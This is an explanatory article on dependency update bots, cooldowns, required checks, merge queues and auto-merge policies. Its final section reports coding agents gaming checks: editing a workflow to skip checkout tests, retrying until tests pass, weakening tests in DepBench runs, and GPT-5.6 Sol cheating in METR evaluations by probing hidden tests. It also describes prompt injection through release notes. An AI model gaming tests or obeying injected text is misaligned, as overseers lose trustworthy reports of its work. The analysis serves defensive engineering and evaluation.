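GitHub says a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers, or a compromised build system. The best-known dormant backdoor is the one in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. An attacker planted it after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust, and it was discovered in 2024. Insanitybit puts the time to detection at five weeks, so a cooldown of three or seven days would not have helped.

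Delays work less predictably against sabotage by maintainers. Some npm package developers have deliberately shipped destructive updates as a protest. If the damage is obvious on the first day, other users will report it and a delay will help. If the code waits for a certain date or harms only some users, it can easily go unnoticed for more than three days. When an attacker compromises a build system, the malicious code goes out through the publisher's normal release process, so the release may not look unusual enough for anyone to inspect it closely.

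Waiting also postpones ordinary bug fixes. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, points out that a cooldown lengthens the time a project runs on outdated versions. The extra delay is probably minor for most projects. In the study of technical lag described earlier, dependencies were still an average of 25 days behind three months after projects adopted Dependabot, and the default cooldown would add at most about three days.

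A delay can also cause trouble when a publisher corrects a mistake. Suppose a bot waits three days before proposing each release. Version 2.4.0 comes out on Monday with a serious bug, and 2.4.1 fixes it on Wednesday. The bot will propose the faulty version on Thursday and the fix on Saturday, unless the publisher withdraws 2.4.0. The project would have the bug for two days, just as it would without a delay, but it would get the bug later, when the maintainers may already have heard about it from other users.

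### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown depends on "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". Projects that don't wait install the malicious release first. They get hacked, somebody notices, and the registry removes the release before the cautious projects adopt it. If everyone waited a week, there would be no early victims, and the malware might go unnoticed until everyone installed it at once.

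The usual argument is that a delay can work without anyone getting hacked first, because security companies and researchers find most malicious releases by examining new packages. ReversingLabs says its automated system detected the eslint-config-prettier attack. Heffner reports in *patch fast let it bake* that the security company Socket flagged the malicious axios release about six minutes after publication, though it stayed online for about three hours. A delay would have helped for almost all of that time without relying on a victim to reveal the attack.

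This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from individual cases. GitHub's review and Santos-Grueiro's figures cover how long malicious releases stayed online, but don't distinguish those found by scanners from those found by victims. It's also unlikely that everyone will wait, because people still install packages by hand and some projects will opt out of the default. So the situation Paterson describes probably won't fully arise, but the remaining early users would still bear more of the risk.

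Insanitybit also argues that the short lifetimes of past attacks don't show what attackers would do if most projects waited, because those attackers could count on fast updates. An attacker could, for example, write code that does nothing for ten days. Victims would then have nothing to notice during the delay, but a scanner could still find the code, so the value of waiting would depend even more on scanners.

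Attackers have shown little sign so far of adapting to the delay. On 21 October 2026, three months after Dependabot's default changed, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting to language models. According to StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents*, it was gone from Python's registry by 13:00 UTC, less than two hours after the attacker built it. A three-day delay would have avoided this attack, though one case is weak evidence about the others.

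Insanitybit would rather limit what a malicious package can do. Package managers could run installations in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the developer's files or the network, and registries could require logins that resist phishing. A sandbox would have blocked much of the malware that runs during installation, but not the altered versions of chalk and debug, whose code ran later in users' browsers.

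Insanitybit also proposes signed records of where and when each release was made. Santos-Grueiro tested a pnpm setting that uses such records to refuse a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for earlier releases. In his survey of npm malware, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier evidence to compare. The setting flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence. For now, a one-day wait appears to stop more of these attacks.

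Paterson instead proposes an upload queue at the registry. Publishers would upload releases as they do now, but the registry would hold each one for several days before making it available to everyone. During that time, scanners could examine it and volunteers could try it knowing the risk. The registry would also notify all the package's maintainers, who would often notice if none of them had made the release. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition.

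A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, including a developer who installs one package by hand. But it would delay urgent fixes, so the registry would need a faster route for them. An attacker with a stolen account would then have good reason to claim that a malicious release was urgent. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster manual reviews while still running every automated check in full.

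## What should have to pass before an update merges itself?

A waiting period only affects when a bot proposes an update. The project's merge conditions then determine whether the update merges automatically, and a code host can treat those conditions as met even if no test has run. So before a team decides which updates to trust, it has to make sure its tests run on the bot's pull requests and on the combination of changes that ends up on the main branch.

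### Checks that pass without testing anything

Since GitHub's auto-merge waits only for required checks, maintainers should first confirm that the tests on the bot's pull requests are required. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, the option to turn on auto-merge appears only on pull requests that can't merge immediately. If the option is missing while the tests are still running, they probably aren't required.

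The rules also have to cover the right branch. One maintainer of an open-source organisation told GitHub that they had followed its auto-merge recipe step by step and added rules meant to require builds on three versions of Java. Some of Dependabot's pull requests merged regardless of the build results. GitHub tells users to require checks on the target branch, the one that receives the change. The maintainer seems to have written the rules for Dependabot's own branches instead, which would explain why failed builds didn't block the merges.

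Even a required check may not test anything. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists "skipped" and "neutral" alongside "success" as results that satisfy the requirement. The effect of a skip depends on what GitHub skipped:

| What happened | Effect on a required check |
|---|---|
| A filter on file paths or branches skipped the whole workflow | The check stays pending and blocks the merge |
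| A condition skipped one job inside the workflow | The job reports success |
| GitHub skipped a job because an earlier job it depends on had failed | The skipped job may not block the merge |

The case in the last row can let through an update that doesn't compile. Suppose a workflow has a build job followed by a test job, and the project requires only the test job. If the build fails, GitHub skips the tests, and the skipped tests may count as passing.

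GitHub's remedy is to make the required job run even when the jobs before it fail. A project can add a final job that accepts nothing except real successes, and require that one:

```yaml
  merge-gate:
    if: ${{ always() }}
    needs: [unit, integration]
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: |
          test "${{ needs.unit.result }}" = "success" &&
          test "${{ needs.integration.result }}" = "success"
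```

If GitHub skips or cancels either set of tests, this job fails and the pull request stays open.

A workflow that GitHub skips entirely is safer because its pending check blocks the merge, but it also blocks harmless changes. An older version of GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* suggested adding a second workflow with the same name that prints "No build required" and passes whenever the real one doesn't run. This is risky for dependency updates, which often change only the manifest and lockfile, usually in the repository's top folder. If the real workflow runs only when the source code folder changes, every such update gets the workflow that always passes. GitHub now advises against requiring workflows that can be skipped.

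CircleCI, which runs automated builds, faced the same choice in 2025. It had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes, but announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would not report them at all, so that a required check has to run and pass before a merge.

### Tests that need credentials

Integration tests connect the software to outside services such as a database or a payment company, and they often need a password or token, which is a problem for update bots. GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* explains that workflows triggered by Dependabot get read-only access to the repository and none of the secrets normally stored for workflows. The restriction still applies if a maintainer re-runs the workflow. GitHub (2021) said it extended these limits to keep potentially malicious code from running with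 a project's privileges.

An integration test without its password will normally fail on every update. One of GitHub's three suggestions is to add a condition that stops the workflow from running for Dependabot. If a team attaches that condition to a required job, GitHub skips the job and counts it as a success, so the integration tests never run on the changes that merge without a person. Some teams get the same result without the condition, because their test suites are written to skip any test whose password is missing.

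A better solution is to store a separate credential as a Dependabot secret, which GitHub does pass to the bot's runs. A malicious new version of the library could steal that credential during the tests, so the credential should give access only to a test account.

### Two changes that pass separately

Suppose a shop's website uses version 3.2.0 of a date library. Dependabot opens a pull request to upgrade to version 4.0.0, which removes the function `parse_loose`. The website doesn't call this function, so the tests pass. On the same day, a developer opens a pull request for a new delivery page that calls `parse_loose`. The developer's branch still has version 3.2.0, so its tests pass too.

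The two pull requests change different files, so they don't conflict as text and GitHub will merge both. The main branch then contains a call to a function that no longer exists, even though every check passed. *Homu*, a technical note on merge bots, gives a similar example in which one change renames a function and another adds a call to the old name.

A project can prevent this by requiring each branch to be up to date with the main branch before it merges. After the upgrade merges, the developer has to bring it into the delivery page's branch and rerun the tests, which now fail. This requirement slows merging because pull requests have to go one after another. If ten are ready and each build takes half an hour, the last one merges five hours later.

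### The merge queue, step by step

A merge queue automates this process. The idea goes back to Graydon Hoare, creator of the Rust programming language, who stated what he called the Not Rocket Science Rule: "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". In a passage quoted by Graphite, which sells merge-queue software, Hoare recalls an earlier system in which developers could commit sloppy work to one repository and an automated process rejected whatever broke the tests. *Homu* credits the rule to Ben Elliston and says that Hoare built a program called bors around 2013 to apply it to Rust. Jane Street's *Making never break the build scale* describes the simple version, in which a build bot combines each pull request with the latest main branch before evaluating it.

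GitHub made its own merge queue generally available in July 2023. It works on public repositories owned by organisations and, for customers of GitHub's enterprise cloud plan, on private ones, according to GitHub's *Today we are announcing the general availability of pull request merge queue* (2023). Following the process in GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, the shop's two changes would go through it like this:

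1. Dependabot's upgrade passes its own checks and joins the queue. GitHub creates a temporary branch containing the main branch plus the upgrade, and starts the required checks on it.
2. The developer's delivery page joins a few minutes later. GitHub creates a second temporary branch containing the main branch, the upgrade and the new page, and starts the checks there without waiting for the first build.
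3. The first build passes, and GitHub merges the upgrade.
4. The second build fails because `parse_loose` is missing. GitHub removes the delivery page from the queue and gives the reason on its pull request.

If the first build had failed, GitHub would have removed the upgrade, rebuilt the second branch without it, and merged the delivery page. The order in the queue decides which change is removed. If the delivery page had joined first, GitHub would have removed the upgrade, and a person would have had to notice that a bot's pull request was stuck.

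The queue catches only the problems its tests expose. In a language such as Python, the second build fails only if a test opens the delivery page.

### What a queue costs

The merge queue's main drawback is the extra test runs. Suppose ten pull requests join the queue together, each build takes half an hour, and there are enough machines to run them all at once. If everything passes, the queue needs ten runs and about half an hour, on top of the runs each pull request had before joining. If the third one fails, GitHub has to rebuild the seven behind it, which brings the total to 17 runs and about an hour. Testing all ten one at a time would take five hours.

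Flaky tests make this worse. If 2% of runs fail for reasons unrelated to the change, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the ten builds fails (1 − 0.98^10), which removes a good change from the queue and forces the ones behind it to start again. GitHub has a setting that lets a pull request with a failed build merge anyway if the last build in its group passed. This works for flaky tests because the last build contains all the earlier changes, but it has the same weakness as rerunning a failed build until it passes.

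An urgent update can be moved to the front of the queue, but GitHub then rebuilds everything already in progress. A team that does this for every security fix will slow down everyone else's work.

To use the queue, a project has to add a trigger to its workflows so that they run on the queue's temporary branches. Without the trigger, GitHub never gets a result for the required check and the merge fails, which is annoying but safe. GitHub uses the same list of required checks for pull requests and for the queue. One user in *Pull Request Merge Queue Public Beta Feedback* works around this with a "fake build" that always passes on the pull request, followed by a real build in the queue. This saves half the runs and is safe as long as every change has to go through the queue. If someone later turns the queue off, changes can merge after passing only the fake build.

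The built-in token that auto-merge workflows for update bots normally use can't add a pull request to a merge queue, so the workflow needs a personal or app token with permission to merge. Because this token grants more access than a test password, the project should keep it out of any job that installs or runs the new library.

The merge queue can also fail. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) reports that a fault in GitHub's merge queue made some merges undo earlier ones between 16:05 and 20:43 UTC on 23 April 2026. It affected groups of more than one pull request in projects that squash each pull request into a single commit. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. All the commits still existed, but the affected main branches had the wrong contents, and GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically. Running the tests on the main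 branch after each merge might have caught some of this, though a merge that cleanly undoes a change may also remove that change's tests.

### Which updates do published policies allow?

Several organisations have published their rules for auto-merge. They mostly agree on the size of update to allow and differ on nearly everything else.

GOV.UK's *Manage dependencies with Dependabot* cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to apply updates as soon as possible, ideally automatically. It argues that traditional human review may offer little security benefit and that teams should rely mainly on thorough tests and security scanning. An internal proposal, RFC-167, lists the criteria for GOV.UK's merge service and explains why reading a change isn't enough to detect malicious code.

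GOV.UK still has a checklist for updates that a person must review. For an unfamiliar library, the reviewer compares the old and new code, looks for oddities such as encoded text or requests to outside domains, and confirms that the registry has the same version. Most maintainers do far less before merging. GOV.UK doubts that even this review would expose an attacker, so a quick look at the release notes is very unlikely to.

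The Norwegian guide comes from Nais, a platform for running applications that began at the country's labour and welfare administration. Nais' *Dependabot with auto-merge* includes a script that makes passing tests and up-to-date branches mandatory, which closes the first gap described above. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Dependency auto-merge policy* (2023) proposes a trial for Sirius, one of the office's systems, although the office recommends against auto-merge elsewhere.

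| Policy | What merges itself | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *govuk-dependabot-merger* | Patch and minor updates in the sample settings, which each team can change | No failing run of the project's main workflow |
| Nais | Patch and minor updates, and all updates to GitHub Actions components | Required tests pass on an up-to-date branch |
| *Automatically merging dependabot PRs* | Patch and minor updates | The repository's required checks pass |
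| Office of the Public Guardian | Patch and minor updates, in one group | Adequate tests, and releases at least three days old |
| Renovate | Development tools, and production libraries in well-tested projects | Tests pass on an up-to-date branch |

Nais' exception for GitHub Actions components, which lets even major updates merge automatically, is the most debatable rule here. A fault in such a component usually breaks a workflow without affecting the running service, so the team finds out without its users noticing. But a pull request's tests don't run components used only for deployment, so they can't catch faults in them. Deployment steps also tend to hold a project's most powerful credentials, and the trivy-action attack showed that attackers target GitHub Actions components. Treating these components like any other production dependency would be safer.

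### Who published the update, and where does it run?

By default, the merge service in *govuk-dependabot-merger* doesn't merge updates to external dependencies unless a team opts in. This makes sense because an organisation knows who can publish its own libraries and can ask them what changed. However, an update to an internal library can still bring in external changes. *Do not merge subdependency updates* (2023) describes a patch update to one of GOV.UK's own libraries that also updated two external packages, neither of which the new release mentioned. When GOV.UK dropped its rule against such updates, *Ignore subdependencies* (2023) acknowledged that this created a small risk of attack, which the team considered acceptable.

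The Office of the Public Guardian is stricter about indirect dependencies. Its policy rules out pull requests that only refresh the lockfile, because Renovate can't apply the three-day wait to the packages inside them. Renovate's maintainers see these refreshes as low-risk. Both positions are reasonable. A refresh is unlikely to break much, but an attacker's release can fall within the version ranges a project already allows.

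Renovate recommends auto-merge most readily for development tools, such as ESLint or the test runner Jest. A passing build is unusually good evidence for these updates because the build uses the tool itself. But if an updated test runner stops finding half of the test files, the build still passes as long as the remaining tests do. A project can guard against this by failing the build when the number of tests drops. Development tools don't reach users, but they run on developers' computers and build machines, so the waiting period matters as much for them as for production libraries.

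### How good do the tests have to be?

Every policy here depends on good tests, but none sets a numerical minimum for coverage. Renovate asks for "good test coverage" and the Office of the Public Guardian for "adequate" coverage. Where only part of a repository has good tests, the office sensibly splits the updates by folder or language and auto-merges only those for the well-tested part.

The University of Cambridge has the opposite default. Since 10 August 2026, its shared Renovate settings have applied a "moderate" level of auto-merge unless a project opts out, in which case the project has to write down why. The university's example of a project that might opt out is a system that staff deploy by hand, with no staging environment and very few tests. The team can also see from the written reason what it would have to fix before turning auto-merge back on.

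Will Larson takes a more relaxed view in *Automatically merging dependabot PRs*. Within days of setting up auto-merge on about a dozen repositories at work, he found that a faulty update had merged because a test was missing. He considers this useful pressure to improve the tests, not a reason to abandon auto-merge. That is reasonable for an internal tool or a blog, where a faulty update does little harm, but in a payment system it would harm customers.

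Before a team relies on its tests, it can check how good they are by deliberately breaking a copy of an important library, for example by changing the value a function returns, and seeing whether the build fails. This is a small version of Hejderup and Gousios's experiment, and a team would learn more about its own project from an afternoon of it than from a coverage percentage.

### Checks after the merge

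Some faults will pass every check, so a policy should also limit the harm they do. In a gradual release, the team sends the new version to a small share of users first and compares their results with everyone else's.

Suppose the shop's checkout handles 2,000 purchases an hour, and the team releases each update to 5% of customers. That group should make about 100 purchases an hour, or 17 in ten minutes. If an update breaks checkout completely, the group's purchases drop to zero, and the team can be nearly certain of the fault after ten minutes. By then the shop has lost about 17 purchases, compared with about 333 if the team had released the update to everyone.

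Smaller faults are harder to see. With an average of 100 purchases an hour, chance will often move the count by ten in either direction. An update that makes one purchase in twenty fail would lower the average to 95, and nobody could detect that in an hour. Gradual release is therefore poor at catching faults that affect only a few customers, though it works well for those that affect most.

What the team measures also matters. If the checkout wrongly shows a customer that a successful payment was declined, the software reports no errors, and only the count of completed purchases reveals the problem.

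People also need a way to stop the automation. When GOV.UK began work on a trial of automatic deployment in April 2020, it added a "freeze deployments" switch that any developer could use, according to *How and why we switched to continuous deployment on GOV.UK* (2021). A team with auto-merge should freeze merges whenever it freezes deployments. Otherwise updates pile up on the main branch and all reach users together when the freeze ends, which makes a new fault much harder to trace. GitHub's merge queue can limit how many pull requests merge at once for a similar reason.

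After someone reverts a bot's update, the project is out of date again, so the bot may propose the same release on its next run and auto-merge may accept it. Whoever reverts the update should therefore also set the bot to ignore that version.

In a request for comments (RFC) on auto-merge, engineers suggested tighter limits than the ordinary working day. One proposed auto-merging only from 11:00 to 16:00, Monday to Thursday, and another wanted a sign that colleagues were present, such as a "Good morning" thread in the team's chat.

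### A policy for one service

The shop's checkout service could combine these rules as follows. The waiting times come from the Ministry of Justice's *Dependabot guidelines*, which set longer waits for larger updates so that other users have more time to report problems.

| Update | Minimum age | Who decides on the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 days | Automatic |
| Minor | 7 days | Automatic |
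| Major | 14 days | A developer |
| Security update | None | Automatic for patch and minor, a developer for major |

Every update has to pass the merge gate shown earlier, which requires the unit and integration tests to have run and succeeded. The integration tests make a purchase in the payment company's test environment, using a credential that works nowhere else. For updates of any size, the rule should verify who wrote the change as well as which account triggered the run. Automatic merges go through a merge queue between 11:00 and 16:00, Monday to Thursday. Each production update goes to 5% of customers for an hour before everyone gets it.

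The team also allows ten open version updates at a time. GOV.UK recommends at least ten because a low limit has blocked security updates and contributed to incidents. The Ministry of Justice says security updates have a separate limit, so this one doesn't affect them. Because the two disagree, the higher limit is the cautious choice.

The payment library's patch release, version 2.3.5, comes out on a Monday, and the bot proposes it on Thursday. It changes the library's reply from "ok" to "succeeded". The unit tests pass because their fake payment library still replies "ok". The integration test makes a real call to the test environment, the checkout rejects the reply, and the gate blocks the merge. If the team had told GitHub to skip that test for Dependabot and required the test job directly, the update would have merged. The 5% release would then have been the only remaining check, and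 the missing purchases would have shown up within about ten minutes.

Version 4.0.0 of the date library, a major release, waits 14 days, and auto-merge stays off for it. A developer reads the release notes, sees that `parse_loose` is gone, and searches the code for it. The developer finds no calls and adds the upgrade to the queue. A change to the delivery page, queued behind the upgrade, fails there, and its author rewrites one line. All this takes perhaps half an hour of someone's time, which is manageable for the few major updates a service gets in a month.

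Once a week the bot groups all patch and minor updates to development tools into one pull request. This week the group has eight updates, and the build fails. The team allows one automatic rerun in case the cause is a flaky test. When that fails too, a developer splits the group in half and finds that a new version of the code checker fails on some old code. The other seven updates merge that afternoon and skip the gradual release, since none of them reaches customers. If the group had included a major update, the whole pull request would have waited for a developer, because a group should follow the strictest rule that applies to any update in it.

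## Does a passing build mean as much when an AI agent wrote the change?

A passing build is usually weaker evidence for a coding agent's change than for an update bot's. A coding agent is a language-model system that reads a repository, edits files, runs commands and submits changes. The merge conditions described so far rely on the author of a change having no influence over the checks, which is true of an update bot but often not of an agent. An agent can edit the tests, and it can keep revising its code until they pass. It also writes new code, which is more likely to be wrong than a new version number. However, an agent can repair code that a new library version breaks, which an update bot can't do.

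Agents already submit many changes. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reports on 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 116,211 repositories by August 2025.

### How an agent differs from a bot as an author

An ordinary version bump touches only the manifest and lockfile. Anyone can check it by running the package manager's own update command and comparing the results, which should match unless an indirect dependency has had a new release in the meantime. An agent's change can't be checked this way, because the same agent may write different code if it gets the same task twice. Test results from other projects can help assess a library release, since thousands of projects receive the same one, but they don't help with code an agent wrote for a single repository.

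*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests and found that 29.5% added code that imports a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency to the manifest. Agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added. The risk in an agent's pull request therefore comes mostly from the code the agent writes rather than the libraries it adds.

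An agent can also change the build itself. Suppose one is working on the shop's website from the earlier examples and can't get the checkout tests to pass. It could edit the workflow that runs them:

```diff
-      run: pytest
+      run: pytest --ignore=tests/checkout
```

The job keeps its name, so GitHub still treats it as the required check, and it now passes. When a pull request edits a workflow, GitHub normally runs the edited version on that pull request. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a "circular verification failure", because the change has altered the process that is supposed to verify it.

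The study covered pull requests merged in the summer of 2025. About 4.5% of those from agents changed both the application's code and its build or deployment configuration, and roughly three quarters of these changed the build pipeline. So circular verification was possible in a little over 3% of the agents' merged pull requests, plus those that changed only the configuration. Most of the edits were probably legitimate, such as adding a build step for a new feature, but a passing build doesn't show whether an edit was one of these or one that removed a test.

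A person reading the change could catch problems that a passing build misses. In two matched samples, 43% and 56% of the agents' mixed pull requests merged without a comment or review from anyone other than the author, versus 19% of comparable pull requests by people. Someone may still have read the agents' code, since the developer who assigned the task could have checked it before submitting. But the difference also appeared among outside contributors, who can't merge their own work. Reviewers commented on or formally reviewed 83% of the pull requests these contributors wrote themselves and 64% of those that came from agents.

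When tests fail, a bot leaves the update for someone else to deal with, whereas an agent reads the error message, edits the code and runs the tests again.

A bot only copies a library's release notes into its pull request, whereas an agent may read them and act on them. This is useful when the notes explain how to replace a removed function, but an attacker who has taken over the library can write the notes too. An instruction to delete a failing test or run a certain script would have no effect in a bot's pull request, but an agent might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it means that text accompanying a release can do harm even if the library's code is clean.

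### What happens when the agent retries until the tests pass

Retrying makes a green build less reliable even if the agent never edits a test. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. On the easy tasks, 90% of its attempts are correct, compared with 10% on the hard ones. Every correct attempt passes the tests, but so do 20% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

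If the agent gets one attempt at each task, the results are:

| Result | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tests pass | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong, tests pass | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Wrong, tests fail | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Of the 600 green builds, 500 (83%) are correct and 100 (17%) are faulty. The tests catch 80% of faults. At the same catch rate in the earlier table on bots, only 1% of green builds were faulty. The agent's share is higher because half of its attempts are wrong to begin with, compared with an assumed 5% of a bot's updates.

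Now suppose the agent retries until the tests pass, and each attempt is independent of the last. Every task eventually gets a green build. The share of those builds that are correct is:

easy tasks: 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 97.8%

hard tasks: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 35.7%

Since there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the overall share is the average of the two, or 67%.

For any particular task, a green build is exactly as reliable as it was with one attempt. The overall figure falls because hard tasks now make up a larger share of the green builds. With one attempt, 360 of the 500 hard tasks failed and never reached the main branch, so hard tasks accounted for only 140 of the 600 green builds. With unlimited attempts, those 360 tasks eventually pass too, and hard tasks account for half of the green builds.

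| Attempts allowed | Green builds | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| 3 | 813 | 601 | 212 | 74% |
| 10 | 981 | 661 | 320 | 67% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 668 | 332 | 67% |

Unlimited attempts produce 168 more correct changes than a single attempt, but also 232 more wrong ones, so fewer than half of the additional passing builds are correct. It therefore helps to know how many attempts a change took, which the final green check doesn't show. In this example, a change that passes on the first attempt is correct 83% of the time, compared with 52% for one that first passes on the second attempt and 38% for one that first passes on the third.

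Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent learns something from each failure. Suppose the error messages help, so that after one failure the agent gets hard tasks right 40% of the time instead of 10%. Then 82% of its green builds are correct, about the same as with one attempt, and it finishes all the tasks. But the agent may learn mainly what the tests check. If wrong attempts pass 40% of the time after the first failure instead of 20%, and the agent gets no better at the tasks themselves, only 62% of its green builds are correct. Which case is more realistic probably depends on how much information the error messages give about the actual fault.

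### DepBench: upgrades that need code changes

In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DepBench to test how well agents handle updates that bots can't complete. They started with 4,660 merged pull requests opened by an update bot, to which a person had then added code or test changes. In one, Dependabot changed the version number of glob, a library for finding files, from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 in a project called js-wacz. The new version replaced the function `glob.sync` with `globSync`, so a developer changed the code and tests that used the old function.

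The researchers split each pull request into the version change, the developer's repair and the changes to the tests. They then ran the project's build and tests with four combinations of these parts, and kept the pull request only if every result was as required:

| Library version | Developer's repair | Updated tests | Required result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | No | Pass | The project worked before the upgrade |
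| New | No | Yes | Fail | The version change alone isn't enough |
| New | Yes | Yes | Pass | The developer's repair is enough |
| Old | Yes | Yes | Fail | The repair doesn't work without the upgrade |

The last combination excludes tasks that an agent could solve without upgrading the library. Only 203 pull requests, or 4.4%, made it into the benchmark: 68 from JavaScript's npm and yarn, 65 from Java, 40 from Go, 20 from Rust and 10 from Python.

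Each agent received the project as it was before the upgrade, an instruction to make the upgrade, and an hour to do it. It could run the existing tests and look up the library's documentation, but it couldn't see the developer's repair or the updated tests. The researchers added those tests after the agent had finished.

They tested three models, each with several harnesses. A harness is the program that runs a model and gives it tools for reading files and executing commands. The table shows the share of the 203 tasks that each combination solved:

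| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.5% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.4% | Not tested | 43.3% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | Not tested | 28.1% | 26.1% |

The best of the ten combinations of model and harness solved 100 tasks, and 65 tasks went unsolved by all ten. With one run per task, the best score has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 56%. GPT-5.5 solved 30 more tasks with the Copilot CLI harness than with Claude Code, so a team can't judge an agent by its model alone.

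Luo and colleagues didn't test three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, on the upgrades and used them only to classify the failures. The best current agents would probably score higher than 49.3%. The researchers also tested no open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tasks are much harder than an average update because the researchers selected pull requests that needed a person's help.

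### Why the upgrades failed

The most common problem was an incomplete migration, in which the agent made some of the necessary changes but missed others. It appeared in 460 of the 1,262 failed runs, or 36%. In a typical case, the agent had to move a project from version 3 to version 4 of OpenAI's JavaScript library. The new version changed both how a program sets up its connection and how it requests a reply, so a repair that updated only the import would fail.

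In 397 failed runs the agent's code ran but did the wrong thing, and in 361 the agent misdiagnosed the problem. One run can fall into several categories. The labels are uncertain, because the two models that assigned them had only moderate agreement, and a third model settled the differences.

Luo and colleagues don't report how many failed runs had passed the tests that the agent could see. A project with auto-merge would have accepted those changes. The failure categories give only a rough idea of the number. An ordinary build would catch most of the 215 runs in which the project didn't install or build properly. The 397 runs with wrong behaviour are more worrying, because whether a build catches them depends on what the existing tests check.

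One of those failures shows how existing tests can lead an agent to a wrong repair. The ArcadeDB project was upgrading Gremlin, a query language its database supports, from version 3.7.4 to 3.8.0. In the new version, adding one to the largest 64-bit integer produces an error. ArcadeDB's old test required a number. Codex and Copilot CLI, both using GPT-5.5, added code that preserved the old behaviour. Their repairs would probably have passed the old test, but they failed the updated one, which required the error.

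Developers had changed existing expected results, stand-ins or test data along with the code in 142 of the 203 tasks, so an agent that edits a test during an upgrade is often doing what a good developer would do. This makes cheating harder to spot. Luo and colleagues counted only clear cases of weakening or bypassing tests as tampering. They found it in 71 failed runs, or 3.5% of all 2,030 runs, but didn't label the successful ones.

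### Passing the tests by cheating

Cheating can affect results much more than this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

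In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
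|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but their range shows how misleading a passing test can be when the model has found a way around the task. An automated build accepts any change that passes, as in the last row, unless someone adds a way to detect cheating.

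These results don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary repositories. METR's tasks include hidden tests that the model can look for, and METR believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects the rate. A developer who asks for a small feature may rarely see such cheating. But hiding the tests doesn't fully prevent it, because GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes found information about them.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

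A change can also pass the tests without gaming them and still not be good enough to merge. In a separate study in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

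People don't always agree on what to merge, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for that approval rate, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and others for poor style or failure to follow the project's conventions. Only the functional failures count as false passes here, so the share of false passes is lower than the share of rejections. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest models in the study date from 2025, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. The lack of comments does match auto-merge, where nobody reviews the change before it merges.

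Agents did much better in pull requests that developers chose to submit. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025. Projects merged 84% of them, compared with 91% of the same developers' human-written pull requests. About 55% of the merged Claude Code pull requests needed no revision, close to the 59% for human-written ones. When people revised the agent's work, it was most often to fix a bug.

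The two results are compatible. The developers in the second study picked the tasks, saw the agent's work and could discard bad attempts before anyone else saw them. The 84% therefore reflects an agent and a developer working together, and is weak evidence of what would happen if every change that passed the build were merged automatically.

### When the tests reject a correct change

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark that an earlier model, o3, didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them.

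In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description didn't mention that name, so a working solution that called the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

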